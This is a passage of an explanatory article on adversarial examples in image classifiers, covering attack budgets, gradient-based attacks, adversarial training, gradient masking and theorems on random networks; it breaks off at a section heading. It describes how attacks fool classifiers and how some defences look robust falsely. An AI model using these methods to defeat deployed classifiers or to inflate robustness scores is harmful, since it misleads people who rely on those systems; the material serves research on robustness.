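# Do all differentiable classifiers have adversarial examples, and when is a misclassification the network's fault?

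## What are adversarial examples and attack budgets?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a classifier gets it wrong. In the best-known cases, an attacker adds a faint pattern to a photograph. People see the same picture as before, but a neural network that labelled the original correctly gives the altered copy a different label. The practice is older than deep learning. By 2004, spammers could get past simple spam filters by adding innocuous words to their messages. Most of the theory and measurement concerns images, though, partly because the size of a change to an image is easy to express as a number.

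### Scores, margins and gradients

A classifier is a function that takes a list of numbers, x, and returns one score for each class. The predicted label is the class with the highest score. Research on adversarial examples usually uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cat, frog and truck. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, so x holds 3,072 numbers, each between 0 and 1, and the classifier returns ten scores.

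The margin is the score of the predicted class minus the score of its nearest rival. If "cat" scores 4.1 and "dog" scores 3.6, the margin is 0.5. Changing the image changes the margin, and the label switches when the margin falls below zero. The inputs where the label switches form the decision boundary.

Neural networks are differentiable almost everywhere, so anyone with access to the network can compute how fast the margin rises or falls as each of the 3,072 input numbers changes. These rates form the gradient with respect to the input. (Training uses a different gradient, taken with respect to the network's weights, which an attacker leaves unchanged.) Moving the input against the input gradient lowers the margin as quickly as possible, at least for a short distance.

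If the margin were a linear function of the input, the straight-line distance from x to the boundary would equal the margin divided by the length of the gradient. With a margin of 0.5 and a gradient of length 2, the boundary would be 0.25 away. Many networks consist of linear pieces joined together. Petersen and Zech (2025) prove in *Mathematical theory of deep learning* that the same formula holds for such a network with two classes, as long as the step to the boundary stays inside one piece. A network is therefore easy to attack at x when its margin there is small or its gradient is long.

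### Norms and budgets

An attacker adds a perturbation δ to an input x, producing the new input x + δ. A norm measures the size of δ. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single entry of x. The attack budget ε is the largest perturbation size that a test allows, measured in the chosen norm.

The most common budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255 in L∞. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the budget allows a change of up to eight steps on that scale, or about 0.0314 on a scale from 0 to 1. An attacker may change all 3,072 colour values in an image by that much at once, which gives a perturbation with an L2 length of 0.0314 × √3072, or about 1.74.

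Researchers also test CIFAR-10 models with an L2 budget of 0.5. This budget allows every number in the image to change by only 0.009, a little over two steps out of 255, or a single number to change by half the full range, which the L∞ budget forbids. A model that withstands one kind of attack may therefore fail against another. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) points out that networks robust to changes spread across the whole image can be much weaker against changes to a few pixels.

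Budgets also vary by dataset. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 robust models. Twenty come from the CIFAR-10 test with an L2 budget of 0.5. The other 166 come from L∞ tests, with a budget of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and the hundred-class CIFAR-100, and 4/255 for the larger photographs of ImageNet. These budgets are conventions that stand in for the harder requirement that the altered picture still look like the original.

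For a given norm and budget, robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Nobody can try every perturbation, so in practice researchers report the share that the model classifies correctly under every attack they tried.

### The discovery in deep networks

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, set out to check an assumption that most people in computer vision took for granted: if a network labels an image correctly, it will also label correctly anything very close to that image. They chose a wrong label and looked for the perturbation of smallest L2 length that would make the network output it, with all pixel values kept between 0 and 1. An exact solution is hard to compute for a deep network. They settled for an approximation, in which an optimiser minimised a weighted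 sum of two quantities: the size of the perturbation, and the network's loss for the wrong label. (The loss is a number that is high when the scores disagree with a given label, so lowering it pulls the prediction towards that label.)

The search succeeded for every network and every image tested. The paper shows a random selection of photographs that AlexNet, which had transformed image recognition a year earlier, classified correctly at first but labelled "ostrich" after changes that are hard to see.

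Random noise is far less harmful than adversarial perturbations. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a small network with two hidden layers fell to 0% accuracy under adversarial perturbations with a root-mean-square size of 0.058 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Random noise of size 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused no errors, and noise of size 0.3 caused an error rate of 5%. The direction of the adversarial perturbations caused the errors, and a direction drawn at random almost never does.

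Szegedy and colleagues also found that images perturbed to fool one network could fool others. The small network misclassified 20.3% of the digits altered to fool a somewhat larger one. Some images also fooled networks trained on separate data. These results made it hard to attribute the errors to accidents of a single training run, and researchers began looking for a better explanation almost immediately.

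### Attacks and adversarial training

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) replaced the slow 2013 search with a single step, now known as the fast gradient sign method. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss for the correct label, then moves every number in the image by the full budget ε, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative.

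Projected gradient descent repeats a smaller version of that step. It starts from a random point within the budget, computes the gradient, and moves each number by a small amount in the direction that raises the loss. The attack then moves any number more than ε from its original value back to that limit, which is the "projection" in the name, and repeats the process from the new image. With a budget of 8/255, a typical step is 2/255. The extra steps matter because the gradient changes as the image changes, so the direction that looked best at the start may not be best later.

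Adversarial training uses the same procedure as a defence. Each round perturbs the training images to raise the network's loss, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on those perturbed images. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) wrote this as a two-layer problem in which training chooses the weights θ to minimise the average, over the data, of the maximum loss L(θ, x + δ, y) that an attack can produce with any allowed perturbation δ, where x is the image and y is its correct label.

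The method worked, but it lowered accuracy on unaltered images. Their CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of these correctly, against 95.2% for ordinary training. It classified 45.8% correctly after 20 steps of projected gradient descent at 8/255, and 56.1% after the one-step attack. The second score is higher because the weaker attack missed perturbations that the stronger one found. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) estimates that, with the customary ten attack steps, each round of training also takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

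That gap between attacks points to a lasting measurement problem. A successful attack proves that a harmful perturbation exists within the budget, but a failed attack doesn't prove that none exists, because it may have searched badly. One cause of bad searches is gradient masking, in which the gradients don't lead an attack to adversarial examples that exist.

Croce and Hein (2020) showed in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* that a network can look robust because its gradient vanishes. When a network assigns the correct class a probability extremely close to 1, the gradient of the usual loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and projected gradient descent has no direction to follow. Multiplying all the scores by a large constant can cause this without changing any prediction. In one published CIFAR-10 defence,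 the gradient was zero at almost every pixel value, and the defence looked robust. Dividing the scores by a constant restored the gradient and gave a much lower, more accurate estimate of robustness.

AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning by the user. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that set their step size automatically, and one of these uses a loss that doesn't change when the model's scores are rescaled. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients, only repeated queries to the model. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks.

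Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. For all but two, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, and for 13 the drop was more than 10%. They proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test, and RobustBench, the public ranking of robust models, uses it. In Bunzel's comparison of the ranked models, the most robust model for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 has 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack. Its accuracy on unaltered images is 93.6%, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary model.

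### Three definitions

Calling a prediction wrong requires a right answer to compare it with. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) noticed in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* that researchers had been using three different definitions of the right answer. Here, h is the classifier, c is the function that returns the true label, and x′ is the perturbed input x + δ.

| Name | x′ is adversarial when | In words | Possible for a perfect classifier? |
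|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | h(x′) ≠ h(x) | the prediction changes | yes |
| Corrupted instance | h(x′) ≠ c(x) | the prediction differs from the original input's true label | yes |
| Error region | h(x′) ≠ c(x′) | the prediction differs from the perturbed input's own true label | no |

The definitions coincide under two assumptions. The classifier must label the original input correctly, so that h(x) = c(x), and the perturbation must not change the true label, so that c(x′) = c(x). All three definitions then compare h(x′) with the same label. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, observe that both assumptions roughly hold for accurate classifiers and small perturbations, which is why researchers can often use the definitions interchangeably.

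The second assumption fails for large perturbations. Suppose an attacker redraws a handwritten 3 until it is plainly an 8. A perfect classifier correctly outputs "3" before the change and "8" after. Its prediction has changed and no longer matches the original's label, so the altered digit is an adversarial example under the first two definitions. Under the error-region definition, a perfect classifier has no adversarial examples at any perturbation size, because it makes no errors.

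At the extreme, an attacker allowed to change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image uniformly grey, as Mądry and colleagues noted. A classifier must give all these grey images the same label, so its robust accuracy by the original labels cannot exceed 10% on a test set with ten equally common classes. The true label of a grey square is a separate question. Petersen and Zech reserve a distinct value for inputs that show nothing relevant.

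The first two definitions can also err in the opposite direction and make a classifier look more robust than it is. Consider a small case of the setting Diochnos and colleagues studied, simple rules over strings of random bits. Suppose the true answer is "yes" exactly when ten particular bits are all 1, and a learning algorithm learns a rule that requires those ten and ten irrelevant bits to be 1. The learned rule is wrong on only about one string in a thousand. To change its output from "no" to "yes", an attacker must set all twenty bits to 1, which takes ten flips on average. But setting just the ten relevant bits to 1, which takes about five flips, changes the true answer to "yes" while the rule still outputs "no". A test that looks only for changed predictions will miss this mistake.

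Standard benchmarks use the corrupted-instance definition, which compares the prediction on the perturbed image with the label stored for the original. This comparison is fair as long as the budget is below the label-changing distance, the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the image's true label. A small human study by Bartoldson and colleagues suggests that 8/255 is too large a budget for some CIFAR-10 images. Petersen and Zech avoid this problem by requiring that an adversarial example keep the original's true label, and that the classifier be right about the original and wrong about the altered copy.

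The definitions leave open whether every classifier must have adversarial examples or a better one could avoid them. They also leave open whether the network is at fault when an attack changes its prediction, since the attack may have changed the right answer too.

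## Does every differentiable classifier have adversarial examples?

An attacker who may alter an input without limit can change the answer of any classifier that uses at least two labels, differentiable or not. Differentiability gives the attacker a direction to move in and, under some conditions, an upper limit on how far they have to go, though that limit can be large. Some smooth classifiers have no small adversarial perturbations around the inputs that matter, so differentiability does not guarantee that such perturbations exist. Most of these results concern changed predictions, whether or not the new prediction is a mistake.

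### The boundary argument

If a classifier labels one image "cat" and another "dog", we can gradually fade the first image into the second. Every blend is a possible input, because its pixel values stay between 0 and 1, and the classifier gives it some label. The label starts as "cat" and ends as "dog", so it must change somewhere in between. Near that change, there are inputs with different labels that are arbitrarily close together.

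Every input therefore has a label-changing perturbation of some size, since the attacker can always replace it with an image that has another label. For CIFAR-10 images, the perturbation needed is at most √3072, or about 55.4, in L2 and at most 1 in L∞. Some inputs, those next to the decision boundary, have arbitrarily small label-changing perturbations.

The argument doesn't depend on how the classifier computes its answer. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to single pixel values, and a nearest-neighbour rule assigns the label of the most similar stored image. The argument covers both because they have decision boundaries, even though neither gives an attacker a useful gradient.

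The argument rests on two premises. First, the classifier must use more than one label. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) points out that a classifier that gives every input the same label is perfectly robust but has poor accuracy. Second, the input space must be connected, meaning that it has no gaps. Image files break this premise because their colour values are whole numbers, but a slightly weaker conclusion still holds. An attacker can turn the cat image into the dog image by changing one colour value by 1 at a time, which takes at most 3,072 × 255 = 783,360 steps. The label must change at one of these steps, so two images that differ by 1 in a single colour value get different labels.

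Those two images may be murky blends that people would disagree about, rather than photographs anyone would take. Even a perfect classifier has to switch from "cat" to "dog" somewhere, so the useful question is how far the boundary lies from ordinary images.

### How far the attacker has to go

Suppose the classifier labels x "cat" and the nearest rival is "dog". Let m be the margin between those two scores at x, and let G be the length of the margin's gradient there. The attacker moves x a distance t straight against the gradient. At first the margin falls by G per unit of distance, but this rate can change as the image changes. The second derivatives of the margin measure how quickly it changes. If they never exceed β in size, in any direction and at any point on the way, then after a distance s the margin is still falling at a rate of at least G − βs. Adding up over the whole step gives

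margin after a step of length t ≤ m − tG + βt²/2.

The middle term is the drop that a linear margin would show, and the last term is the most that curvature can give back. Now set t = 2m/G. The right-hand side becomes −m + 2βm²/G², which is zero or less exactly when G² ≥ 2βm. When that condition holds, the attacker reaches the boundary within a distance of 2m/G, which is at most twice the linear estimate m/G. (The derivation assumes that the step keeps all pixel values between 0 and 1.)

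*Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert, 2022) proves a more general theorem that contains this result. With an L2 budget of ε, an attacker can change the label of every input for which m/G is at most ε/2 and at most G/(2β), so the share of such inputs is a lower bound on the share whose label can be changed. The bound on second derivatives holds for networks with bounded weights and smooth activation functions (the non-linear functions inside each unit), such as the sigmoid and tanh.

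ReLU networks, the common kind built from linear pieces, have kinks where second derivatives don't exist. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, avoid this problem by measuring how much the gradient changes. Their lemma implies that if the gradient changes by no more than half its original length anywhere within 2m/G of x, a single gradient step of length 2m/G reaches the boundary. They use it to prove that networks with random weights have small adversarial perturbations. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) takes the same approach to random convolutional networks, showing that the output is small and that the gradient is long and changes slowly.

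Curvature doesn't matter if the gradient is long enough everywhere. Dohmatob and colleagues note that if its length never drops below some positive value g anywhere in the region classified as "cat", the boundary is at most m/g away. An attacker who keeps following the gradient downhill can't get stuck in that region, because that would require a gradient of zero. The condition is demanding because a single point where the gradient is zero violates it.

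Whichever result applies, the step is sure to produce a mistake only if it is shorter than the label-changing distance.

### How far the attacker can be held off

A limit on how fast the margin changes gives the opposite guarantee, that small enough perturbations cannot change the label. If the margin never changes by more than K per unit of distance, where K is called a Lipschitz constant, then a perturbation shorter than m/K lowers the margin by less than m. The margin stays above zero, so the label stays the same. With a margin of 0.5 and K = 2, no perturbation shorter than 0.25 changes the label. For a linear margin, K equals G, so m/K is the exact distance to the decision boundary.

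Finding a good value of K for a deep network is hard. Petersen and Zech give a standard bound, computed from the size of the weights, but it grows exponentially with the number of layers, so dividing the margin by it gives a guaranteed distance close to zero. They also describe two better methods. The first bounds the rate of change only within some distance R of the image, which gives a guarantee up to m/K or R, whichever is smaller. The second gives the network a range for every pixel and computes upper and lower bounds on each unit's value, layer by layer. If the final margin is positive across its whole range, no perturbation within the pixel ranges changes the label. This takes only a constant factor more computation than an ordinary prediction, but the computed ranges may be wider than the true ones.

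A bound on curvature gives a guarantee too. No direction lowers the margin faster than G at the start, and the rate of decline can grow by at most β per unit of distance. The boundary is therefore at least (√(G² + 2βm) − G)/β away. When G² ≥ 2βm, it is also at most (G − √(G² − 2βm))/β away, a slightly sharper form of the earlier result. For an image with a margin of 0.5 and a gradient of length 2, the two formulas give these limits:

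| Bound on curvature, β | Boundary is no nearer than | Boundary is no further than |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (linear) | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 0.236 | 0.268 |
| 4 | 0.207 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 0.174 | no limit from this argument |

*Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) computes robustness guarantees for deep networks from similar curvature bounds. These bounds can be very large for networks trained without a curvature penalty, especially deep ones, which makes the guaranteed distances small.

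Low curvature makes an attacker's success easier to prove, yet Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, found that adversarial training greatly reduces the curvature of the loss, and that penalising curvature directly gives about as much robustness. The table helps to explain this, because for a fixed margin and gradient, lower curvature rules out boundaries that are much closer than the gradient suggests. As β falls from 10 to 0, the nearest possible boundary moves from 0.174 to 0.250. A network with low curvature can still be robust if its margins are large and its gradients small.

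### Smooth classifiers with no small adversarial perturbations

Suppose a classifier labels an image "light" if its average pixel value is above 0.5 and "dark" otherwise. Its score, the average minus 0.5, is linear, so it has derivatives of every order. Suppose also that its two inputs are a completely black CIFAR-sized image and a completely white one. To change either label, an attacker has to move the average by 0.5. The smallest L2 perturbation that does this moves all 3,072 values by 0.5 and has length 27.7. In L∞, the attacker needs a change of 0.5, about sixteen times the usual limit of 8/255. The same construction works for any distance r, using two points more than 2r apart and a flat boundary halfway between them.

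The derivation above still applies to this classifier. Its condition always holds because the classifier has no curvature, and it correctly gives a large distance to the boundary. The attacker can reach the boundary, but that doesn't mean the boundary is close.

Petersen and Zech show that the idea from the two-point case extends to any finite training set in which images of different classes are distinct. If D is the smallest distance between two training images of different classes, there is a ReLU network that labels every training image correctly and has no adversarial example within D/2 of any of them. No classifier can guarantee a larger radius for every training image, because the two closest images of different classes are only D apart and larger balls around them would overlap. The network's depth grows with the logarithm of the number of images, and its width is proportional to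 the number of images times the number of pixels. Rounding off the network's kinks makes it differentiable everywhere and reduces the radius by an arbitrarily small amount.

The theorem guarantees robustness only around the training images, not new ones, and it doesn't show that training would find such a network. Goodfellow and colleagues had similarly argued in 2014 that a large enough network can approximate any reasonable function, including one that is constant around each training point, but that ordinary training doesn't require that property.

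Two smooth classifiers can also be equally accurate but differ greatly in robustness. Fawzi and colleagues describe a task with tiny images that contain either a vertical or a horizontal line. The images with vertical lines are also very slightly brighter throughout. A linear classifier can label every image correctly by adding up the pixels, without using the direction of the line. With four-pixel images, a perturbation of length 0.1 is enough to change its answer, even though the closest images from opposite classes are about 1.43 apart. A quadratic classifier can use the direction of the line instead. It also makes no errors, but an attacker has to alter the line visibly to change its answer.

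*Adversarial Examples from Dimensional Invariance* (2023) comes closer than most work to a claim about all differentiable classifiers. It starts from the topological theorem that no continuous function can match the points of a space one-to-one with the points of a space of lower dimension. A CIFAR-10 classifier reduces 3,072 numbers to ten, yet after training it gives different scores to different training images. The paper therefore treats the classifier as approximately one-to-one and concludes that it must be approximately discontinuous, with sudden jumps that appear as adversarial examples.

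The weak step in the argument is going from whole spaces to a training set, which is a finite collection of points. A randomly weighted average of the pixel values reduces 3,072 numbers to one and gives almost every image a different value, yet a small change to any image changes the average only slightly. The paper's experiments do support a more modest claim, that in autoencoders (networks trained to reproduce their input), a narrower middle layer was associated with greater sensitivity to changes along the gradient than to random changes. This tendency in trained networks does not establish a distance within which every classifier must fail.

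A universal claim about small perturbations therefore needs further assumptions about either the network or the data. In *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) make assumptions about the data and prove that, for certain classes of problems, every classifier has adversarial examples.

### Flat gradients, ripples and gradient masking

The condition G² ≥ 2βm guarantees a nearby boundary. The boundary may also be nearby when the condition fails, whether because the gradient is close to zero or because the curvature is high.

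As an example of a flat gradient, suppose a score s falls by 1 for each unit of distance towards the boundary. An input with s = 1 is then one unit from the boundary. Replacing the score with tanh(10s) squeezes it into the range from −1 to 1 but keeps its sign the same everywhere, so no prediction changes and the boundary stays where it was. At the input, however, the gradient drops from 1 to about 0.00000008. Dividing the margin by the gradient now gives an estimated distance of about 12 million units.

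Adding a small ripple to the original score, so that it becomes s + 0.02 sin(100s), gives it high curvature. The ripple moves the boundary by less than 0.02, but the second derivative reaches 200. At an input with s = 0.534, the slope is reversed, so small steps against the gradient lead away from the boundary and soon stop in a dip, where the margin is 0.527. An attacker who takes longer steps, or who ignores the ripple, still finds the boundary about half a unit away.

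In practice, these failures occur as gradient masking. The defence examined in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) had a loss surface full of spikes and local minima, much like the ripple, and plain gradient descent was unlikely to succeed on it. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) stresses that such defences exploit weaknesses in some attacks but do not remove the adversarial examples.

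*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) sorts the causes into three groups. Some defences shatter the gradient, for instance by adding an operation that has no derivative. Others choose part of the computation at random, so the gradient differs each time the attacker computes it. A third kind of defence runs a network many times in a row, which can make the gradient vanish or explode.

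Masking can also distort estimates that involve no attack. The CLEVER score estimates the size of the smallest successful perturbation by sampling gradients around an input, which in effect estimates the K in the Lipschitz guarantee. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) tests CLEVER on a staircase function, which is flat almost everywhere and rises in jumps. The sampled gradients miss the jumps, so the score can't serve as a lower bound on the perturbation an attacker needs.

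Gradient masking can occur even in a fully differentiable network with no randomness and no operations that break gradients. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) showed this in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*. They placed a small image-cleaning network in front of an ordinary classifier and froze the classifier's weights. They then briefly trained the front network with adversarial training, using very small weight updates and at most one pass through the data. The combined model kept its accuracy on unaltered images, and fifty steps of projected gradient descent, repeated from five starting points, lowered that accuracy by only a few percentage points. But an attack designed to get around the masking succeeded almost every time. The training method worked every time on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

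Attacks that use no gradients, such as the Square Attack in AutoAttack, did better against these models. Boytsov and colleagues then weakened those attacks by choosing at random among three such models for each query. On CIFAR-10, one of these random groups, built on adversarially trained classifiers, scored 90.8% under AutoAttack and 18.2% under an attack adapted to its design. RobustBench doesn't accept randomised models, but anyone can run AutoAttack on one and get a misleading score.

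The boundary argument implies that an attack with no limit on perturbation size should succeed every time, so if it fails, the problem is in the search. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) includes this test in a longer list of checks for masking.

### Linearity and high dimension

If small adversarial perturbations aren't inevitable, we need another explanation for why ordinary networks have them. Researchers initially speculated that the extreme non-linearity of deep networks was the cause. Goodfellow and colleagues argued instead that nearly linear behavior is enough to cause them when the input has many dimensions.

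A linear classifier multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. With an L∞ budget of ε, the best attack is the fast gradient sign step, which here changes each number by ε in a direction set by the sign of its weight. The score then moves by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. Take 3,072 equal weights whose combined L2 length is 1, so each is 1/√3072, or about 0.018. With ε = 8/255, each number moves the score by only 0.00057, but together they move it by 1.74. If the attacker instead picks each sign by tossing a coin, most of the changes cancel, and the score typically moves by about 0.03. The aligned perturbation moves the score √3072, or about 55, times as far as the random one, although both change every number by the same amount. Fawzi and colleagues prove that for linear classifiers in general, the gap between robustness to random noise and robustness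 to adversarial perturbations grows as the square root of the dimension.

The same arithmetic explains why training on noisy images is a poor defence. Goodfellow and colleagues used the fast gradient sign method to attack a network trained on handwritten digits, and the network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images. Training on images with a random-sign perturbation in every pixel left the error rate at 86.2%, while adversarial training of a similar network reduced it to 17.9%.

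In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) agree that the attacker's effect on the score grows with the number of pixels, but they reject the conclusion because the score itself also grows, as long as the pixels and weights keep the same typical values. The ratio of the attacker's effect to the score, which decides whether the label changes, therefore stays the same.

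To test this, they trained linear classifiers to tell 3s from 7s, once on the original 28 × 28 images and once on copies enlarged to 200 × 200. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7% on unaltered digits. Getting the classifier to misclassify 99% of the digits took perturbations of L2 length 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Spread over the pixels, both come to about 0.16 per pixel, so the classifier was no easier to fool with fifty times as many dimensions.

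Their second example has 10,000 dimensions, more than three times as many as a CIFAR-10 image, but no adversarial examples in the troubling sense. Each image is 100 × 100 pixels, with random noise in the left half. The right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier learns to ignore the left half and add up the pixels in the right. To reach the boundary, an attacker has to turn the right half mid-grey, a perturbation of length 35, and by then people would also place the image between the two classes. So high dimension and a linear score are not enough to produce troubling adversarial examples.

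Dimension can still matter when the useful signal doesn't grow with it. Shi and Ding (2019), in *Understanding and Quantifying Adversarial Examples Existence in Linear Classification*, study two classes that each form a cloud around a centre, with independent noise of size σ in every dimension. If each centre lies 3σ from the midpoint between them, the best linear classifier is wrong on only about 0.1% of inputs. By their formula, an attacker who can move each input by an L2 distance of up to 3σ raises the error rate to 50%. In 3,072 dimensions, the noise in a typical input has a length of about 55σ, so a 3σ perturbation is only about 5% as large. In ten dimensions, the noise has a length of about 3σ, roughly the same as the perturbation. The boundary is equally far from the centres in both cases, but the extra dimensions add noise that makes this distance small by comparison. Tanay and Griffin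 saw no such effect because enlarging their digits also increased the difference between a 3 and a 7.

Even in this model, the best linear classifier changes its answer only when the input moves along the line between the two centres, the one direction that separates the classes. Tanay and Griffin's own explanation focuses on the more worrying perturbations that arise when the classifier's weights point in some other direction. Real images fill only a thin sheet within the space of all possible pixel values. A boundary has to cut that sheet in the right place to separate the classes, but ordinary training and test images give little information about the angle of the cut. If the boundary is strongly tilted, it lies close to the sheet, so a small step off the sheet can cross the boundary.

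Adversarial examples do not require high dimension either. *A New Angle on L2 Regularization* (Tanay and Griffin, 2018) demonstrates this with a two-dimensional toy problem. For any linear classifier and two classes of equal size, the paper shows that the average distance from the training images to the boundary is ½ · D · cos θ, where D is the distance between the average images of the two classes and θ is the angle between the classifier's weights and the line joining those averages. (Misclassified images count as negative distances.) If the averages are 10 apart, the average distance to the boundary is 5 when θ is 0 degrees, 0.87 at 80 degrees and 0.09 at 89 degrees.

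Petersen and Zech give an example in which all the data lie on one line, and a tilted linear classifier labels every data point correctly but has adversarial examples just off the line, which it really does mislabel. They also prove that when the true rule is linear too, any correctly labeled input that is closer to the classifier's boundary than to the true boundary has an adversarial example with the same true label.

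Tanay and Griffin suspect that boundaries tilt in practice because classifiers overfit, turning towards directions in which the images barely vary in order to fit a few awkward training examples. They trained linear classifiers on every pair of MNIST digits, using 81 strengths of a penalty on large weights. Strong penalties kept the weights close to the line between the class averages and kept the boundary far from the data. As the penalty weakened, the classifiers fitted the training images better, tilted further and became easier to fool. Accuracy on new digits was highest at an intermediate penalty, so the most accurate classifier wasn't the most robust.

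Weakening the penalty also changed the type of perturbation that fooled the classifier. A well-regularised linear classifier fails only under visible smudges that resemble an average 3 minus an average 7. At the weakest penalties, tiny perturbations caused errors and the weights no longer resembled anything recognisable. This is much closer to how deep networks fail on photographs.

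## Why are the perturbations that fool neural networks so small?

A linear classifier with random weights is the simplest example. Its score is the sum of d products, each an input number times a weight, and because the weights are random, most of the products cancel. This makes the score about 1/√d of what it would be if the input and the weights pointed in the same direction. The gradient is just the list of weights, so nothing in it cancels. The distance to the decision boundary is the score divided by the gradient's length, which is about ‖x‖/√d, where ‖x‖ is the L2 length of the input.

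For a CIFAR-10 image, d is 3,072 and 1/√d is 0.018, so the boundary lies at about 1.8% of the image's length. If the colour values have a root-mean-square of 0.5, the image has length 27.7 and the boundary is 0.5 away. This distance happens to equal the usual L2 budget for CIFAR-10.

Since 2020, theorists have proved that many deep networks with random weights behave much like this. Training usually starts from random weights, so the theorems describe networks that haven't learned anything yet, and a flip in such a network's output isn't a mistake in any useful sense. The theorems tie the small distance to how networks are built, regardless of the data.

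### Networks with random weights

In these theorems, the network returns one score, whose sign is the label. The input x is fixed, and the weights are random, drawn from a normal distribution scaled so that signals stay roughly the same size from layer to layer. The results hold for most draws of the weights once the layers are large enough.

Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, studied ReLU networks of fixed depth in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. A ReLU unit passes on positive values and outputs zero otherwise, so changing the input switches some units off, which might shrink the gradient to zero. They showed that with layers that narrow this fast, the units that stay on can still produce every direction in the next layer. The gradient's length therefore stays above a constant throughout a ball around the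 input x. An attacker who follows the gradient in tiny steps changes the output's sign within a distance of about ‖x‖/√d, up to a logarithmic factor.

Many practical networks have layers that don't narrow like this. For networks with one hidden layer, Bubeck and colleagues dropped the requirement and replaced the many tiny steps with a single step. They scale the input to length √d. The score and the gradient then both have size about 1, while for smooth activation functions the second derivatives are only about 1/√d. The network is therefore almost linear over any distance much shorter than √d. With ReLU units, the attacker doesn't need the gradient at x, because one direction computed from the weights alone works for nearly any input.

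*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extends the result to any fixed number of layers, as long as no layer is exponentially wider than another. It also proves that some limit on depth is necessary. When the number of layers grows as a power of d, a random ReLU network computes almost the same value for every input, so it acts like a classifier with only one label, and no small step changes its output label.

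The remaining limit on width left open the possibility that exponentially wide networks are more robust than merely wide ones, which was puzzling because the two generalise similarly. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, removed the limit and allowed almost any continuous activation function. Earlier proofs had shown that the network is nearly linear in every direction around x, but Montanari and Wu needed this only along the gradient. The gradient depends on the same random weights as the score, which makes the two hard to separate. However, knowing both fixes only a few combinations of those weights, and the proof treats everything else about the weights as freshly drawn.

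All four results concern fully connected networks, in which every unit receives every output of the previous layer. Image classifiers are often convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) covers these networks with a different argument. Each position in the image holds a short list of numbers, called channels, such as the three colour values of a pixel. Rotating all of these lists in the same way gives a new input that a random network is just as likely to label one way as the other. If the activation function is odd, meaning that σ(−r) = −σ(r), exactly half of the rotated inputs get each label, ignoring scores of zero. In high dimension, almost every rotation is close to any given set that contains half of them, so x has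 a near neighbour with the opposite label.

This argument proves that the neighbour exists but doesn't show how to find it. The guaranteed distance also depends mainly on the number of channels (three for a colour photograph) rather than on the full 3,072 numbers. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, by Daniely and Idan Mehalel, addresses both weaknesses but requires stricter conditions on the network.

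| Result | Width | Depth | Activation | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | each layer much narrower than the last | fixed | ReLU | many tiny gradient steps |
| Bubeck and colleagues | less than exponential in d; for ReLU, also wider than the input | one hidden layer | ReLU or smooth | one gradient step |
| Bartlett and colleagues | no layer exponentially wider than another | fixed | ReLU | one gradient step |
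| Montanari and Wu | no upper limit | fixed | almost any continuous function | one gradient step |
| Daniely (convolutional) | no upper limit | fixed for ReLU, any for odd functions | ReLU or odd | none given |
| Daniely and Mehalel (convolutional) | channels may not grow much from layer to layer | fixed | twice differentiable | one gradient step |

### The 2026 proof, step by step

Daniely and Mehalel prove three facts about a random convolutional network f and an input x with entries between −1 and 1. Each holds with high probability.

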